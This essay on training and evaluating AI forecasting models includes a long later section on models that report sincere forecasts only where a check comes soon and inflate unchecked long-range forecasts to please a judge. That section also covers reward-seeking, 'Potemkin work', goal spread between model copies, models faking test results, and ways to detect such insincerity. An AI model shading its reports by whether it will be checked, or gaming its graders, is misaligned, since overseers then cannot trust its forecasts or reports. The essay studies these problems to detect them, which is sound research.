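Switching to a newer base model replaces many stale facts, but it also makes old training questions unusable because the new model's training data may contain the answers. For a model with a cutoff of February 2026, for example, none of the OpenForesight questions would be about events after the cutoff. The developer has to build a new question set, pay for the training again, and wait longest for the long-horizon questions to resolve.

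The remaining option is to train the model to use evidence and have it take the facts from current articles. Mantic did this in a training run, published by Thinking Machines, that used research gathered in advance. Chandak's team varied the number of news excerpts in each prompt from zero to five so that the model learned to work with different amounts of evidence. This approach requires a dated archive for training and a search for every later forecast.

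Skill at using evidence can also go out of date. A model learns from outcomes how much a minister's announcement raises the chance that a bill will pass, but the announcement may mean much less once the government loses its majority. In *AlphaBet*, more than half of the improvement from training remained when the models had no articles to read. If that remaining improvement came from learning how often various kinds of events happen, it could disappear when those frequencies change. A developer could check whether the improvement lasts by comparing the trained and untrained models, with and without articles, on questions from each later quarter.

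## Whether skill on short questions carries over to long ones

Training on short questions could make long forecasts better or worse. A model trained on one-month questions learns some things that should help at any horizon, such as how to weigh conflicting reports. It also learns how much usually changes in a month, which may mislead it about a year. For example, an announced plan with a 3% chance of completion in any 30-day period has a 31% chance of completion within 360 days. A model that forecasts 3% at both horizons is right about the shorter one, but its expected Brier score at the longer one is 0.289, worse than the 0.221 expected from an untrained model that guesses 40%.

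### What to compare a long-horizon score with

Distant events are harder to predict even for a perfect forecaster, so a developer can't tell whether a model's skill on short questions carries over to long ones by comparing its scores at different horizons. Suppose the evidence a week before a vote justifies a forecast of either 10% or 90%, but the evidence a year before justifies only 30% or 70%. A forecaster who always reports the justified probability has an expected Brier score of 0.09 at one week and 0.21 at one year, though she is equally skilled at both.

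*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tests models in a simulated world that advances in turns. On yes-or-no questions, nine general models had an average Brier score of 0.205 at 30 turns ahead and 0.264 at 210 turns, with a peak of 0.287 in between. At 210 turns, the average model did worse than a constant answer of 0.5. On questions about quantities, the error grew almost fivefold. These results show that long-horizon questions are harder, but not whether training on short-horizon ones would have helped.

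Scores can also improve at longer horizons if the mix of questions changes. Paleka and colleagues warn against comparing Brier scores across question sets with different frequencies of YES. Someone who always forecasts the true frequency of YES scores 0.25 on questions that resolve YES half the time, but 0.0475 on questions that resolve YES 5% of the time.

One remedy is to compare the model with a constant forecast at each horizon. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares models with a constant forecast on a sample of 3,000 Polymarket questions, but does not separate horizons. Suppose 35% of a developer's 30-day questions resolve YES, but only 15% of her 360-day questions do. Her model scores 0.180 on the first set and 0.120 on the second, so it appears to do better at long range. Constant forecasts of 35% and 15% score 0.228 and 0.128, so the model reduced the error by 21% at 30 days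 but by only 6% at 360 days.

If a model forecasts worse a year ahead, that might only reflect how little anyone could know that early. A human crowd forecasting the same questions on the same dates faces the same uncertainty, so the gap between model and crowd is more informative than the model's drop alone. But the crowd's skill may also change with the horizon. Traders in a betting market, for example, have little reason to lock up money for years to correct a price.

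The best way to measure what carries over is to compare the model trained on short questions with a second copy trained on all horizons, because the second copy's score shows how much training could have improved the long forecasts. Both copies should answer the same questions, and the developer should analyse the difference question by question. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* compares pairs of models this way, so neither looks better because it had easier questions.

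### What OpenForecaster's tests cover

OpenForecaster was tested in an unusually wide range of ways, including on questions that resolve as late as 2028. Chandak and colleagues built it by training Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on the 52,183 news questions in OpenForesight and about 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

On a news question, the model gives its best guess and the probability that the guess is right. The reward is one point for a correct guess plus a version of the Brier score, which ranges from −1 for a confident mistake to 1 for a confident correct answer and is 0 for any guess given a probability of zero. When the researchers used only the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions, compared with about 4% when they included the point for a correct guess. That point doesn't depend on the stated probability,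 so the model still gains nothing by misreporting its confidence in its guess.

The main test drew its questions from news outlets that had supplied none of the training questions. The researchers generated 1,000 questions and removed those that a model with web search couldn't answer and those about events that had happened before May 2025. They checked the rest by hand, which left 302 questions that resolved between May and August 2025. OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, a model with about fifteen times as many parameters. It was more accurate than Qwen3-235B but less accurate than some other large models. On 86 questions from FutureX, it had the highest accuracy of the models tested.

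These results concern short horizons, because the model had news from up to a month before each question resolved.

Some preliminary experiments suggest that forecasting skill doesn't carry over easily from one kind of question to another, even at similar horizons. Training on 20,000 news questions raised the Brier-type score on such questions from −0.009 to 0.086 (higher is better), but it didn't improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions improved the Metaculus forecasts but raised the score on news questions only to 0.004. The final training set therefore included both kinds.

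*AlphaBet* also applies the same recipe to GLM-4.5-Air, a larger model that had to find its own articles during testing. Its Brier score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on Forecast-Dojo and improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on FutureX, but the margins of error overlapped in both cases. After training, the model made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, including searches, down from 12.4. The recipe supplies the articles during training, so the model gets no practice finding them.

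Improvements in calibration carried over more widely, including to tests that don't involve forecasting. Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster without articles on SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) and MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects). On all three, its stated confidence matched its accuracy better than the untrained model's did. The training apparently taught the model something general about when it is likely to be wrong.

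This is encouraging for long horizons but not conclusive. Calibration on chemistry facts requires a model to estimate the limits of its own knowledge, while calibration on questions about 2035 also requires it to estimate how fast the world changes. The model that gave 3% in the opening example could be perfectly calibrated on a chemistry exam and on 30-day forecasts but still poorly calibrated on long-range questions.

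### Consistent forecasts for 2028

The evidence about longer horizons comes from checking whether forecasts contradict one another, which can be done before the outcomes are known. For example, a model that gives a 60% chance that a treaty will be in force in 2028 should give a 40% chance that it won't be.

The paper's main text reports a 44% reduction in contradictions on a measure based on the profit a trader could make from them, and a 19% reduction on a statistical measure. A table in the revised version and the researchers' own write-up, *OpenForecaster*, give reductions of only 15% and 4%. The abstract of *Curating the Future*, the version for the ICML 2026 conference, claims an improvement without giving a figure.

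The smaller figures are safer to use because they come from the revision's detailed results. They are also uneven. Violations fell by 75% and 42% on a check that compares forecasts for two events with a forecast that both will happen, but contradictions between a forecast for an event and a forecast for its opposite rose by 46% and 37%. On the statistical measure, the overall score moved only from 0.172 to 0.165.

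Even a large improvement in consistency would not show that the forecasts had become more accurate. Suppose the treaty has a 60% chance of being in force in 2028. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance that it will be in force and a 90% chance that it won't is consistent, but her expected Brier score is 0.49 on both questions, where lower is better. Another who gives 60% and 50% contradicts himself, but his expected scores are 0.24 and 0.25. Consistency checks can find some errors, but they can't detect forecasts that are inaccurate but consistent with each other.

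Chandak and colleagues use the checks because earlier research found that more consistent forecasters also tend to be more accurate. That research could measure accuracy only on questions that had resolved, all of them before September 2024. To treat consistency as a sign of accuracy in 2028, a developer has to assume the relationship holds at longer horizons. A correlation across forecasters also doesn't guarantee that training a model to be more consistent will make it more accurate.

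### AI systems at different horizons

ForecastBench includes questions with horizons from a week to ten years, so it could eventually provide much better evidence. Its organizers compare AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters by July 2026. One of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms.

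These rankings are mostly evidence about short horizons. A new system joins the main leaderboard 50 days after submission, so its first ranking there excludes questions that took longer to resolve. A preliminary leaderboard ranks systems after about ten days, using only questions generated from data series such as share prices. The results in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* have the same limitation. Each of the 200 data-series questions in the paper's sample has eight scheduled resolution dates, but only the dates at 7, 30 and 90 days had passed when the evaluation ended.

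Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* argues that resolved questions are skewed towards the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial reason to stress the benchmark's limits, but the dates support its claim. The comparison with humans is also indirect, because the superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024, on different questions, and the Institute adjusts for difficulty with a statistical method that becomes less reliable with time.

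Good Judgment reports that GPT-4.5 mostly copied market forecasts when prompts included them, and its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's. This is another problem for any test of long-horizon skill, because a model that copies prices would seem to carry its skill over to every horizon for which a market exists, even if it had no skill of its own.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark that compares models' forecasts with market prices from the same time before resolution, which accounts for early forecasts being harder. Both generally became more accurate as the outcome approached. Some models beat the market at the longer lead times, but market prices reflected late news faster and were more accurate near the end. However, the shortest lead times are under three hours, and 81% of Prophet Arena's questions are about sports, according to the *OpenForecaster*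 write-up, so the longer lead times are not very long. The result also doesn't show why some models had an early advantage, which could as easily reflect thin trading as good judgement.

Training results split by horizon would be more useful, but few exist. *AlphaBet* found its largest gains on the earliest forecasts, but the two trained versions it compared had both been trained on all the horizons in the test. Turtel and colleagues also trained on mixed horizons in *Future-as-Label*, so neither experiment shows how a model trained only on the shorter questions would do on the longer ones.

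### People at different horizons

Human forecasters face the same shortage of feedback. PredictionBook, a public website where hobbyists record and judge their own forecasts, has one of the larger collections of long-range predictions, but only 1,369 of 47,548 predictions in one set had horizons longer than five years.

| Time to resolution | Predictions | Brier score | Estimated frequency of YES after a 50% forecast |
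|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 45% |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 35% |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 36% |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 32% |

The Brier scores improve with the horizon, more likely because people asked different questions than because distant events are easier to predict. Forecasters gave more extreme probabilities at long range, as they would if the questions had more obvious answers. Accuracy on any one question can still get worse as the time to resolution grows.

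The last column comes from straight lines fitted to half the forecasts of people who had made at least 25. The fits beyond one year are rough, but they clearly show that events happened less often than people expected and that the error was larger beyond a year. People who had made more than 100 predictions were much more accurate overall, with an average Brier score of 0.153 against 0.245 for people who had made only one. Yet they too overestimated the chance of events more than a year away. This is evidence about whether skill carries over, because most of their practice was on questions that resolved within a year.

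Early resolution may explain part of the bias. The table groups questions by how long they took to resolve, so an event with a five-year deadline that happens after six months counts as short-horizon. This leaves too many events that did not happen in the long-horizon rows. Community forecasts on 798 Metaculus questions also overestimated change at long range, but grouping those questions by horizon has the same weakness. The Brier score on Metaculus did get worse, from 0.151 for horizons under a year to about 0.17 for longer ones.

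The record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead is thin. Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that past forecasting exercises were hard to learn from, partly because many forecasts were vague or came without probabilities. Philip Tetlock and colleagues later scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about slow-moving variables, up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster, as forecasts looked further ahead, on subjects where specialists had no advantage at shorter range.

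That last finding suggests that an advantage at one horizon can reflect real understanding that also helps at the next. But the experts hadn't learned their subjects by practising on one-month questions, and their shortest forecasts looked five years ahead. The study is better evidence that some subjects remain predictable for decades than that training a model on short questions will teach it to forecast that far ahead.

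### A direct test

The most direct test would be to train a model only on short questions and test it on long ones. No one seems to have published such a test, but a developer could run one in replay by comparing three versions of the same model on new questions with horizons of 90 to 360 days. One version would have no forecasting training, one would train only on horizons of up to 30 days, and one would train on horizons of up to 360 days.

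The two trained versions should get the same number of questions and updates, and the same mix of subjects. Otherwise, training on short questions about football matches might fail to prepare the model for long questions about legislation only because the subjects differ. The developer could match the subjects by asking about the same kinds of events with different deadlines. She should select every question by its scheduled date and hide market prices. She should also test all three versions on short questions to check that the training worked.

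Suppose she gets one of the following sets of Brier scores on the long questions. The numbers are invented.

| Untrained | Trained on 30 days or less | Trained on all horizons | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.220 | 0.192 | 0.190 | Nearly all of the available gain carries over |
| 0.220 | 0.210 | 0.190 | About a third carries over |
| 0.220 | 0.235 | 0.190 | Short questions teach habits that do harm at long range |
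| 0.220 | 0.220 | 0.220 | Even long questions taught the model nothing useful for this test |

Without the version trained on all horizons, she couldn't tell whether the last row showed that skill had failed to carry over to long questions. The model trained on short questions scored 0.220, which might mean that it had learned the wrong lessons, or that no model could have done better with the same training method and evidence.

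The test requires a long window because the training and test questions must be cleanly split. The 360-day training questions have to resolve before the test questions open, and the longest test questions then need another 360 days. This takes about 24 months even if all the 360-day questions in each part open on the same day. In October 2026, gpt-oss-120b's 28-month window would leave about four months of opening dates to divide between training and testing. If the longest questions ran 180 days instead, the developer would have about 16 months to divide. GPT-5.6 Sol's window is too short for either version.

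She also needs enough questions. If d is the smallest difference in average Brier score that she wants to detect, and s is the standard deviation of the difference between two models' scores on a single question, the required number of independent questions is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\, s^2}{d^2}$$

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.02 at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 780 questions if the standard deviation is 0.20. With the same standard deviation, detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 3,100.

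Questions about the same year aren't independent, but this is less of a problem when comparing two models than when estimating how often events happen. Both models are scored on the same outcomes, so subtracting one score from the other cancels some of the luck. Some remains, because if one model forecasts more change than the other, an eventful year will favour it on many questions at once.

If the score differences on different questions had a correlation of only 0.001, the test would need about 3,600 questions instead of 780. With a correlation of 0.01, the effective sample size for a single year could never exceed 100, so the test could reliably detect only differences of about 0.056 or more. For comparison, *Future-as-Label* reported a total improvement of 0.068 on its Metaculus questions. If half of a gain that size carried over to one-year questions, the test would probably fail to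 detect it.

A developer could run a smaller version of the test on existing data. For example, she could take a set of questions with horizons of 7 to 90 days, train one model on those of up to 14 days and another on the full range, and test both on later questions of 60 to 90 days. The training window would be months rather than years, and she could repeat the test over several separate periods to reduce the effect of any one event. If skill didn't carry over from two weeks to two months, there would be little reason to expect it to carry over to a year.

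A good result on short questions would be harder to extend to long ones. Over 14 to 90 days, a model can often do well by assuming that little will change, but that assumption is less safe over ten years. Testing ten-year questions in replay would require models pretrained on old text, and those models may not reason well enough to benefit from the training.

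## Whether the model stays honest where no check comes soon

A model may forecast badly on long-range questions even though it has the skill to do better, because its training never rewarded it for using that skill on them. Arun illustrates this with a fictional model called Requiem in *Recursive forecasting*, which the AI safety organization Redwood Research published in April 2026.

In the story, set in August 2032, Requiem's forecasts for the next week or two are extremely well calibrated. At one month it still beats the best human forecasters. On 7 August its users ask about the presidential election on 7 November. The reasoning in its answer is more polished than in its short-range forecasts, which tend to be dry and hedged. Over the following weeks, events depart from that reasoning, even on intermediate questions that Requiem should have got right, judging by its record. By October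 the users have noticed the same pattern on several long-range questions.

Requiem's training explains the pattern. Its developers could use outcomes as rewards only for questions that resolved within about a month. For questions many months away, they used immediate scores from a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. Requiem therefore learned to forecast the next month accurately, but for anything later it learned to give answers that would impress people.

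The story is fiction, so it is not evidence that any real model behaves this way. Arun can stipulate that Requiem could have made better long-range forecasts. A developer who saw a polished but wrong forecast from a real model would not know whether it was written to impress her or was a mistake on a hard question. But the mechanism is plausible, and simple arithmetic shows how it could work.

### How a judge's approval distorts a forecast

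Suppose a model's reward is a mixture of the Brier score and the approval of a judge who likes to hear that the event will happen. The judge adds a bonus of 0.2 per unit of probability, so a forecast of 0.5 earns a bonus of 0.1. If c is the weight on the outcome, the reward for reporting r is

$$R = -c\,(r-y)^2 + (1-c)\,0.2\,r$$

where y is the outcome, as in the Brier score. The weight c can also stand for the chance that the developer will score an answer against the outcome instead of asking the judge, since the expected reward is the same. A forecaster who believes the probability is q then does best to report

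$$r = q + \frac{0.1\,(1-c)}{c}$$

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The table shows the result for a belief of 0.6. The last column is the expected Brier score if the belief is correct.

| Weight on the outcome (c) | Best report | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

Real judges rarely reward a high number for its own sake. They are more likely to reward reasoning that sounds informed and confident, and the model would choose a number to match that reasoning. The bias could also be downwards if the judge prefers sceptical answers.

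A question's deadline usually shows whether a check is likely, so the model can report its true belief on short questions and exaggerate on long ones. When it believes 0.6, it can report 0.6 on short questions, where c is 1, and 1 on long questions, where c is 0. Its short forecasts are then perfectly calibrated, and testing them does not reveal the exaggeration. Tests on short questions would expose the problem if the model could not tell which questions the developer would check. With c at 0.5 throughout, it would report 0.7 whenever it believed 0.6, and only 60% of the events it rated at 70% would happen.

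The distortion comes from the judge's bonus, not from the shortage of outcomes. If the developer drops the judge and gives every unchecked answer the same fixed reward, the best report is 0.6 for any c above zero, even when she checks only one long forecast in a hundred. Under GRPO, answers to the same question that all get equal rewards have zero advantage and produce no update, so a fixed reward has the same effect as leaving the unchecked questions out. If she checks none of the long forecasts, the reward gives the model no guidance about them.

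### Three policies that agree on short questions

Suppose a developer trains a model only on questions due within a month, and it learns to report 0.6 whenever it believes 0.6. At least three policies fit this record:

- An honest model reports what it believes, whatever the deadline.
- A deadline-follower reports what it believes when the deadline is near, which it treats as a sign that someone will check. Otherwise it writes what will please the reader.
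- A reward-seeker gives whatever answer it expects to earn the most reward soon after answering.

The deadline-follower and the reward-seeker both show horizon-specific honesty, because they are candid where a check is near and persuasive elsewhere. They differ when only one of the deadline and the check is near. The table shows what each model would report if it believed 0.6, knew how the developer would compute the reward, and faced a judge who likes to hear YES.

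| Deadline | Source of the reward | Honest model | Deadline-follower | Reward-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next week | The outcome | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Next week | A judge, at once | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| In two years | A judge, at once | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Two years after a past forecast date (replay) | The recorded outcome, at once | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

The reward-seeker in the table is myopic because it cares only about reward that arrives soon. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* places it in a wider family of AIs that aim to do well in training or to be selected for use. Arun notes that Requiem is myopic but need not want reward. It might want to please its readers instead, and in that case Arun's proposed remedy of rewarding each forecast by comparing it with a later one would not help.

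*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a general problem for AI systems, of which this is a special case. In its example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief tampers with the camera, the AI can predict the misleading picture only if it has somehow represented the tampering. The developers want it to report such facts, so they train it to answer questions about scenes that people can understand with confidence.

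Two kinds of model would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" reports what the AI has worked out about the scene. A "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and the training data contains no such scenes.

Questions due next month correspond to the easy scenes, and questions about the next decade correspond to the scenes that fool people. The honest model corresponds to the direct translator, and the reward-seeker to the human simulator. Forecasting is easier in that a two-year question gets an answer after two years, while the theft of the diamond might never come to light. It is harder in that the diamond is either there or not, while a forecast is a probability, and no single outcome can show that a forecast of 0.9 was insincere.

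Like the theorem by Friedl and colleagues, the diamond example shows that training could produce a human simulator, but not how often it would.

### Which policy training favours

All three policies earn the same reward on short questions, so the result depends on which one the training process finds most easily. One reason for optimism is that a single rule for all dates may be simpler to learn than a rule with an exception. Christiano and colleagues consider it plausible that the most natural way for a model to answer questions is to translate what it already understands. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) also cites experiments in which neural networks fitted simpler functions earlier in training.

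This is a good argument against the deadline-follower, at least if training contains no long questions. An exception for distant dates would never have earned reward, so training would not have favored it. The argument is much weaker against the reward-seeker. According to Redwood Research, seeking reward is also a single simple goal that applies in every context. A model can aim to give the answer that will score well whether it is writing a forecast, an essay or a computer program.

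Some evidence suggests that real models behave partly like reward-seekers. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists current AIs that wrote the expected test results directly into their programs, trained on test data, or played down problems with their work. It describes this behaviour as still somewhat incoherent. These examples show models exploiting weak checks, but none involves a model that became less candid as the deadline moved further away.

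What counts as simple also depends on which features of a question stand out to the model. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether methods for finding the truth on easy tasks also work on harder ones. For one method, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then used it to pick the correct solution to school mathematics problems.

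The study made the task harder by adding distractions, such as a character in the prompt who agreed with a randomly chosen solution. The methods did worse when the distraction stood out to the model. On comments by politicians and others, most methods picked up political leaning even when prompted for factual accuracy. No method was reliable across the study's challenges. These were classification tasks on untuned models, so the results don't show how a model trained to forecast would behave. But they weaken the assumption that a model trained on easy cases will learn to track the truth instead of something that usually goes with it.

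Replay, which trains a model on past questions whose outcomes are already known, is another reason for optimism because it supplies outcomes at longer horizons. This would help with a model that is honest only when its forecasts will be checked soon. If the model were rewarded on outcomes at every horizon up to nine months, it could be insincere only on questions with longer horizons. But the longest stated horizon in the main published training sets is 90 days, and a current model's training window is too short for questions about the next decade.

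Replay does less to change a reward-seeker, whose behavior depends on whether the developer already has the answer, not on how far away the deadline is. It learns from replay that accuracy is rewarded on questions with recorded outcomes, but users mostly ask about events whose outcomes nobody knows. Redwood Research considers it unclear what a reward-seeker would do when no reward will follow, but suggests that it might act as though it could still be in training. In that case it would forecast sincerely whenever it thought the question might be a replay. A question about 2036 can be a replay only if 2036 has already passed, which the model may consider unlikely.

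### Leaving long questions out or letting a judge grade them

A developer who has no outcomes for long questions can leave them out of training or reward answers by how good they seem. Friedl and colleagues also prove a result relevant to this choice, for an idealized agent that earns the highest possible reward in every situation. If its evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, the agent will always give the answers that the evaluator would mark as true, including the wrong ones. Without such mistakes, the agent may either answer honestly or give the answers that the evaluator would mark as true.

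The judge in the reward formula makes a predictable mistake. When it alone decides the reward, an honest report of 0.6 earns 0.12 and a report of 1 earns 0.20, so an agent that maximizes reward cannot stay honest. Honesty remains possible if the developer leaves out questions graded only by the judge. Real training is less thorough than the theorem assumes, and a few such questions might have little effect. Leaving them out still makes sense unless the developer has a strong reason to trust the judge.

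Leaving long-range questions out of the forecasting data may not be enough to keep the model honest about them. A general assistant also learns from ratings of its advice about careers, investments or public policy, and much of this advice contains long-range forecasts. Raters grade these forecasts by impression, even if they don't think of them as forecasts. A developer could ask raters to ignore predictions they cannot check, but a confident prediction may still raise their opinion of the whole answer.

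Harris and colleagues propose telling the model during training how the developer will grade each answer, so that developers can keep an imperfect judge while limiting the harm. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. If the user was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and between 0.5 and 1.5 for agreeing. During training, the prompt described how strongly the evaluator favoured agreement. In the test, it described an evaluator that gave no reward for agreeing with mistakes, a case that never appeared in training.

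| Training | False agreement with the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions assigned at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages in the last row combine two different outcomes. The model learned to follow the description in six of the nine training runs and kept agreeing with users much as before in the other three.

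A developer could likewise label some forecasts as graded by a judge and others as graded by outcome, then ask for long-range forecasts with the outcome label. But the model in the experiment only had to add two digits, so it almost certainly knew the right answers. A long-range forecaster would have to work out an accurate answer, with no practice on long-range questions with the outcome label.

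### Whether myopia is worth keeping

Some researchers regard myopia as a safety benefit, because a model that optimizes only for the next hour has no reason to plan for the next decade. Redwood Research argues that such a model is less likely to deliberately cause safety failures to benefit later models. Suppose, for example, that a model predicts a treaty will fail and also advises the negotiators. If it optimizes for its score in two years, it can gain by giving bad advice, whereas a model that optimizes only for today's reward gains nothing from the treaty's failure.

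The drawback of myopia is what Redwood Research calls "Potemkin work", which looks good wherever someone might check it but may be poor everywhere else. The post is mainly concerned with AI safety research and strategy, where mistakes can stay hidden for a long time. Researchers who try to make models more capable find out sooner whether their ideas work, because they can measure the results of their experiments. A myopic model might therefore speed up AI development more than it helps people manage the risks. Long-range forecasts are also hard to check, and developers may want them for decisions about safety research and strategy.

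Distinguishing the subject of a forecast from what the model optimizes for resolves part of the disagreement. A model must be able to predict slow processes to forecast the year 2036 well, but it doesn't need to optimize for what happens in 2036. Replay can train the model to predict slow processes using immediate rewards, so a developer can lengthen the forecast horizon without lengthening the reward delay. Within the training window, the developer may therefore be able to get useful long-range forecasts from a myopic model.

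Beyond the window, she has to choose whether to reward live forecasts years later. A model that learns to care about such rewards also has a reason to influence events in the meantime. Redwood Research sees some promise in rewards based on long-term measurements, but warns that they could make a model easier for outsiders to manipulate, and that the harm would be greater if the model learned to game the measurements. It therefore recommends that these rewards make up less than half of a model's incentives.

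Myopia may not last, either. A model that cares about reward on its current task will plan further ahead if it treats a whole year of use as one task. According to Redwood Research, if one copy of a model acquired an ambitious goal during use, it might also spread that goal to other copies, for example through shared notes.

### Telling insincerity from inability

When a model's long-range forecasts are poor, the developer needs to know whether the model lacks the skill to do better or isn't giving its best forecast. More practice or better evidence addresses a lack of skill, but insincerity requires a different reward. The developer can look for signs of insincerity without waiting years for the outcomes.

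A developer can compare a long forecast with the model's forecasts of the steps that lead to it. Suppose a treaty can be in force in two years only if parliament approves it next month. The developer asks about the treaty in one conversation and the vote in another, so that the model can't adjust one answer to fit the other. If the model gives the treaty a 90% chance and the vote a 60% chance, the answers contradict each other, because the treaty can't be more likely than a step it requires. The model's good record on one-month questions suggests that the 60% is closer to its actual estimate.

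A single contradiction may only be a mistake. But a sincere forecaster's careless mistakes should fall sometimes toward the number the judge in training would have liked and sometimes away from it. If the model's long-range forecasts consistently err toward that number, insincerity becomes the more likely explanation.

The developer can also ask for the probability that one event happens by each of several deadlines. That probability can't fall as the deadline moves later. Suppose an event has a 3% chance of happening each month if it hasn't happened already. Suppose also that training used outcomes only up to three months ahead, and that the model shifts its forecasts beyond three months by 10 percentage points toward the answer a judge prefers.

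| Deadline | Sincere forecast | Shifted up beyond three months | Shifted down beyond three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 months | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 3 months | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 4 months | 11% | 21% | 1% |
| 6 months | 17% | 27% | 7% |

The downward shift produces an impossible fall from 9% to 1%. The upward shift breaks no rule of probability, so an ordinary consistency check would miss it. The only sign is a jump after the third month, which an election in the fourth month could also cause, so the developer should average over many events with different calendars.

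Even a jump in the forecasts that always appears at the training limit could have a cause other than dishonesty. Training may have taught the model to lower its short-range forecasts, because most events don't happen, but not its long-range ones. To rule this out, the developer could train two copies with judges who prefer opposite answers. If the copies' forecasts jump in opposite directions, the judges' preferences caused the jump.

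The developer can test for a reward-seeker by changing what the prompt says about scoring. She asks the same two-year question twice, saying once that she will score the answer against the outcome and once that a reader will grade it today. The treaty's chances are the same in both cases, so an honest model should give the same forecast, while a reward-seeker that believes the statements should give different ones. A deadline-follower would also give the same forecast twice, because it responds only to the date, so a model that passes this test may still be insincere.

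The statements must not reveal anything about the event. For example, if the prompt says that the outcome of a question with a distant deadline is already available, a sincere forecaster should raise her estimate, because questions that resolve early mostly resolve YES. The developer should also include irrelevant statements, to see how much any change in the prompt moves the forecast.

The model must also believe what the developer tells it. Arun warns that if a model suspects a test, it may go back to writing whatever it expects a quick grader to like, and recommends that developers build a record of keeping their commitments to models. The developer can keep her statements true by using replayed questions, choosing at random which answers to score by outcome and which to give to a reader, and announcing the choice in advance.

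Redwood Research describes a more direct test for reward-seeking, in which developers offer a model full control over its own training in an isolated environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The offer has to be genuine. If developers then train the model not to take it, the model may learn only to distrust such offers.

A short round of extra training can also help show whether a model already had the skill to forecast long questions. Redwood Research expects reward-seekers to respond to a few examples of a new reward, since they mostly need to learn what now earns reward. If a few dozen replayed long questions make a model much more accurate, it probably had the skill already. But any model could quickly learn to lower all its long forecasts by the same amount, which might also make it more accurate. The developer should therefore check whether the model has become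 better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, since a uniform correction would not improve that.

Finally, a developer could try to read the model's expectations from its activations. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes could usually recover the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one. This is encouraging, because a model that is honest only when a check comes soon would also change its answers in response to a cue in the prompt. The developer could fit a probe to the outcomes of short questions and apply it to long ones. If the probe indicated 0.6 where the model reported 1, she would have reason to suspect the model's answer.

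But the probe, like the model, would not have been checked on long questions. It might respond to how hopeful an event sounds, or to what experts are likely to think. Methods that need no labels can fail as well. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested one on picking the "better" of two poems, where the hidden standard was whether a poem mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because the model didn't connect the sun with quality. For a question about 2036, the model may also have no settled probability for a probe to find until it has reasoned about the question.

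### Experiments on honesty beyond checked claims

Recent experiments have tested whether models trained to be honest about claims that developers can check are also honest about other claims, though apparently none has yet tested this on long-range forecasts. The most encouraging result comes from *Spilling the Beans*, in which Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations where it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said honestly whether its answer was true.

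The researchers then gave the model long tasks with secret instructions. In one task, the prompt told it to book flights for a group of visitors, choose only American Airlines even though this was far more expensive, and keep that instruction confidential. When they later asked whether it had a hidden objective, the original model always denied it, while the trained model almost always admitted it. The trained model falsely admitted to a hidden objective in at most 1% of the cases where it had none. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

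Training on simple facts therefore made the model more honest about something the training had never mentioned. But the hidden objective was written in the prompt, so the model only had to repeat it. An honest forecast for 2036 requires a model to form an expectation and then report it, which Li and colleagues did not test. The training also changed only what the model admitted, since it carried out its secret instructions about as often as before.

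Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, deliberately built dishonest models. These models withhold their best answer when they predict that the overseer doesn't know it, and otherwise cooperate. They keep their knowledge, and the strongest resists attempts to extract it much better than earlier such models. A language model's honesty can therefore depend on whether anyone is able to check, without the model losing the underlying skill. The paper doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such a model.

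A developer could use replayed questions to build a similar test for forecasting. She would train one copy of a model on outcomes for questions of up to 30 days and on a judge's approval for questions of 90 to 180 days. She would train a second copy on only the short questions and a third on outcomes at every horizon. She would then test all three on later 180-day questions whose outcomes are known.

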